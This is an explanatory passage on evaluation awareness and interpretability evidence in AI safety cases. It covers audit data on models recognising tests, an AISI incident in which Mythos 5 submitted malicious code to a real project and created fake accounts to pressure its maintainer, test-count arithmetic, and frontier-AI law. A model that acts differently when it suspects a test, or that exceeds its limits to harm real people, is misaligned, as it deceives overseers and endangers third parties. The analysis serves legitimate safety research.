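Internal evidence matters more as models get better at recognising tests, because good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had investigators with interpretability tools review transcripts from its automated audits. A judge then scored each one from 1 to 10 for whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts with a score of 6 or more:

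| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The shares alone do not reveal whether the model behaved better, worse or merely differently when it recognised a test. An intervention could help to answer this. For Mythos 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with being tested, which is the right kind of experiment, although its value depends on whether those representations are the ones the model uses.

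An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why it is hard to establish afterwards whether a model believed it was being tested. In July 2026 AISI was testing models' hacking skills. According to its *Incident Report*, it had given the models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm. In an August statement quoted by Constellation Research, AISI said it was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed they were part of a fictional test.

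The model's written reasoning did not settle the question. Investigators had a summary of it by a smaller model, which, according to The Record, at one point appeared to refuse to continue because the plans involved social engineering and compromised accounts. Even the full reasoning might not have been faithful, as the experiments with hints showed.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI therefore replayed the scenario with changes and found that the model attacked no less often when told the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the same model often called such an attack harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

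In this incident, the model may have attacked because it thought nobody real was involved. If so, telling it that the target was real should have reduced the attacks, but it did not. This is evidence against the explanation but does not refute it, because the model may not have believed what it was told. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by intervening on the model's internal representation of whether the target is real, if they could find that representation and show that the model uses it.

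The answers to the separate question about harm show that a model can call an action harmful in one conversation and carry it out in another. This is a weakness in the rule that a chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. An explanation therefore has to locate a concept of harm in the model and establish whether it affects what the model does. The results for newer models are ambiguous for a related reason, since fewer attacks could mean better conduct in general or only in situations that look like tests.

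### Using a partly faithful explanation in a safety case

An explanation that is exact for only some requests could still reduce the amount of testing. Suppose that it provably predicts harm correctly for 90% of requests and predicts none there. All the harm must then come from the other 10%. To keep the overall rate below one in a million, the rate among those requests has to be below one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 trials without a failure instead of three million. In general, if a share *u* of requests lies outside the proof and the target rate is *p*, the number of trials is about

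*n* = 3*u*/*p*.

Testers must be able to tell which requests the proof covers, so a group of inputs found by running swaps would not work. The share *u* must also stay the same in deployment, but attackers would concentrate on requests the proof doesn't cover. The developer could address this by sending all of those requests to a person or a simpler system. No current method comes close to a proof that covers 90% of what people ask a leading language model.

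Reviewers can also use an explanation to judge other evidence. Suppose a developer has three million trials without a failure, but an internal detector finds signs in 43% of them that the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour as a result. A cautious reviewer would discard those trials. The remaining 1.71 million support a failure rate of only one in 570,000. Even this figure may be too favourable. The trials that offer the best opportunity for serious harm may also be the easiest to recognise as tests, in which case the reviewer has discarded the most relevant ones.

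Most interpretability evidence today fits a third use, which is to search for a fault and report whether anything turned up. Suppose that reviewers think there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden fault. Their search method finds such faults 70% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 1.7%.

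The reduction is useful, but far too small to support a claim about one case in a million. The 70% figure also needs evidence. Researchers can measure it on models they have deliberately misaligned, as in the benchmark Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, but accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

A partly faithful explanation gives stronger grounds for blocking a release than for justifying one. If it points to a harmful mechanism, testers can try to trigger the harmful behaviour, and a single confirmed case refutes a claim that the behaviour never occurs. If testers find no harmful mechanism in the explanation, there could still be one in the parts of the model that it does not cover.

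### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of leading AI models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these duties requires developers to explain a model's internal workings or prove a limit on its harm rate.

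In European law, the ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case requires a company to explain an individual decision to the person it affects. But a company could do this for every customer without establishing how often its model causes harm.
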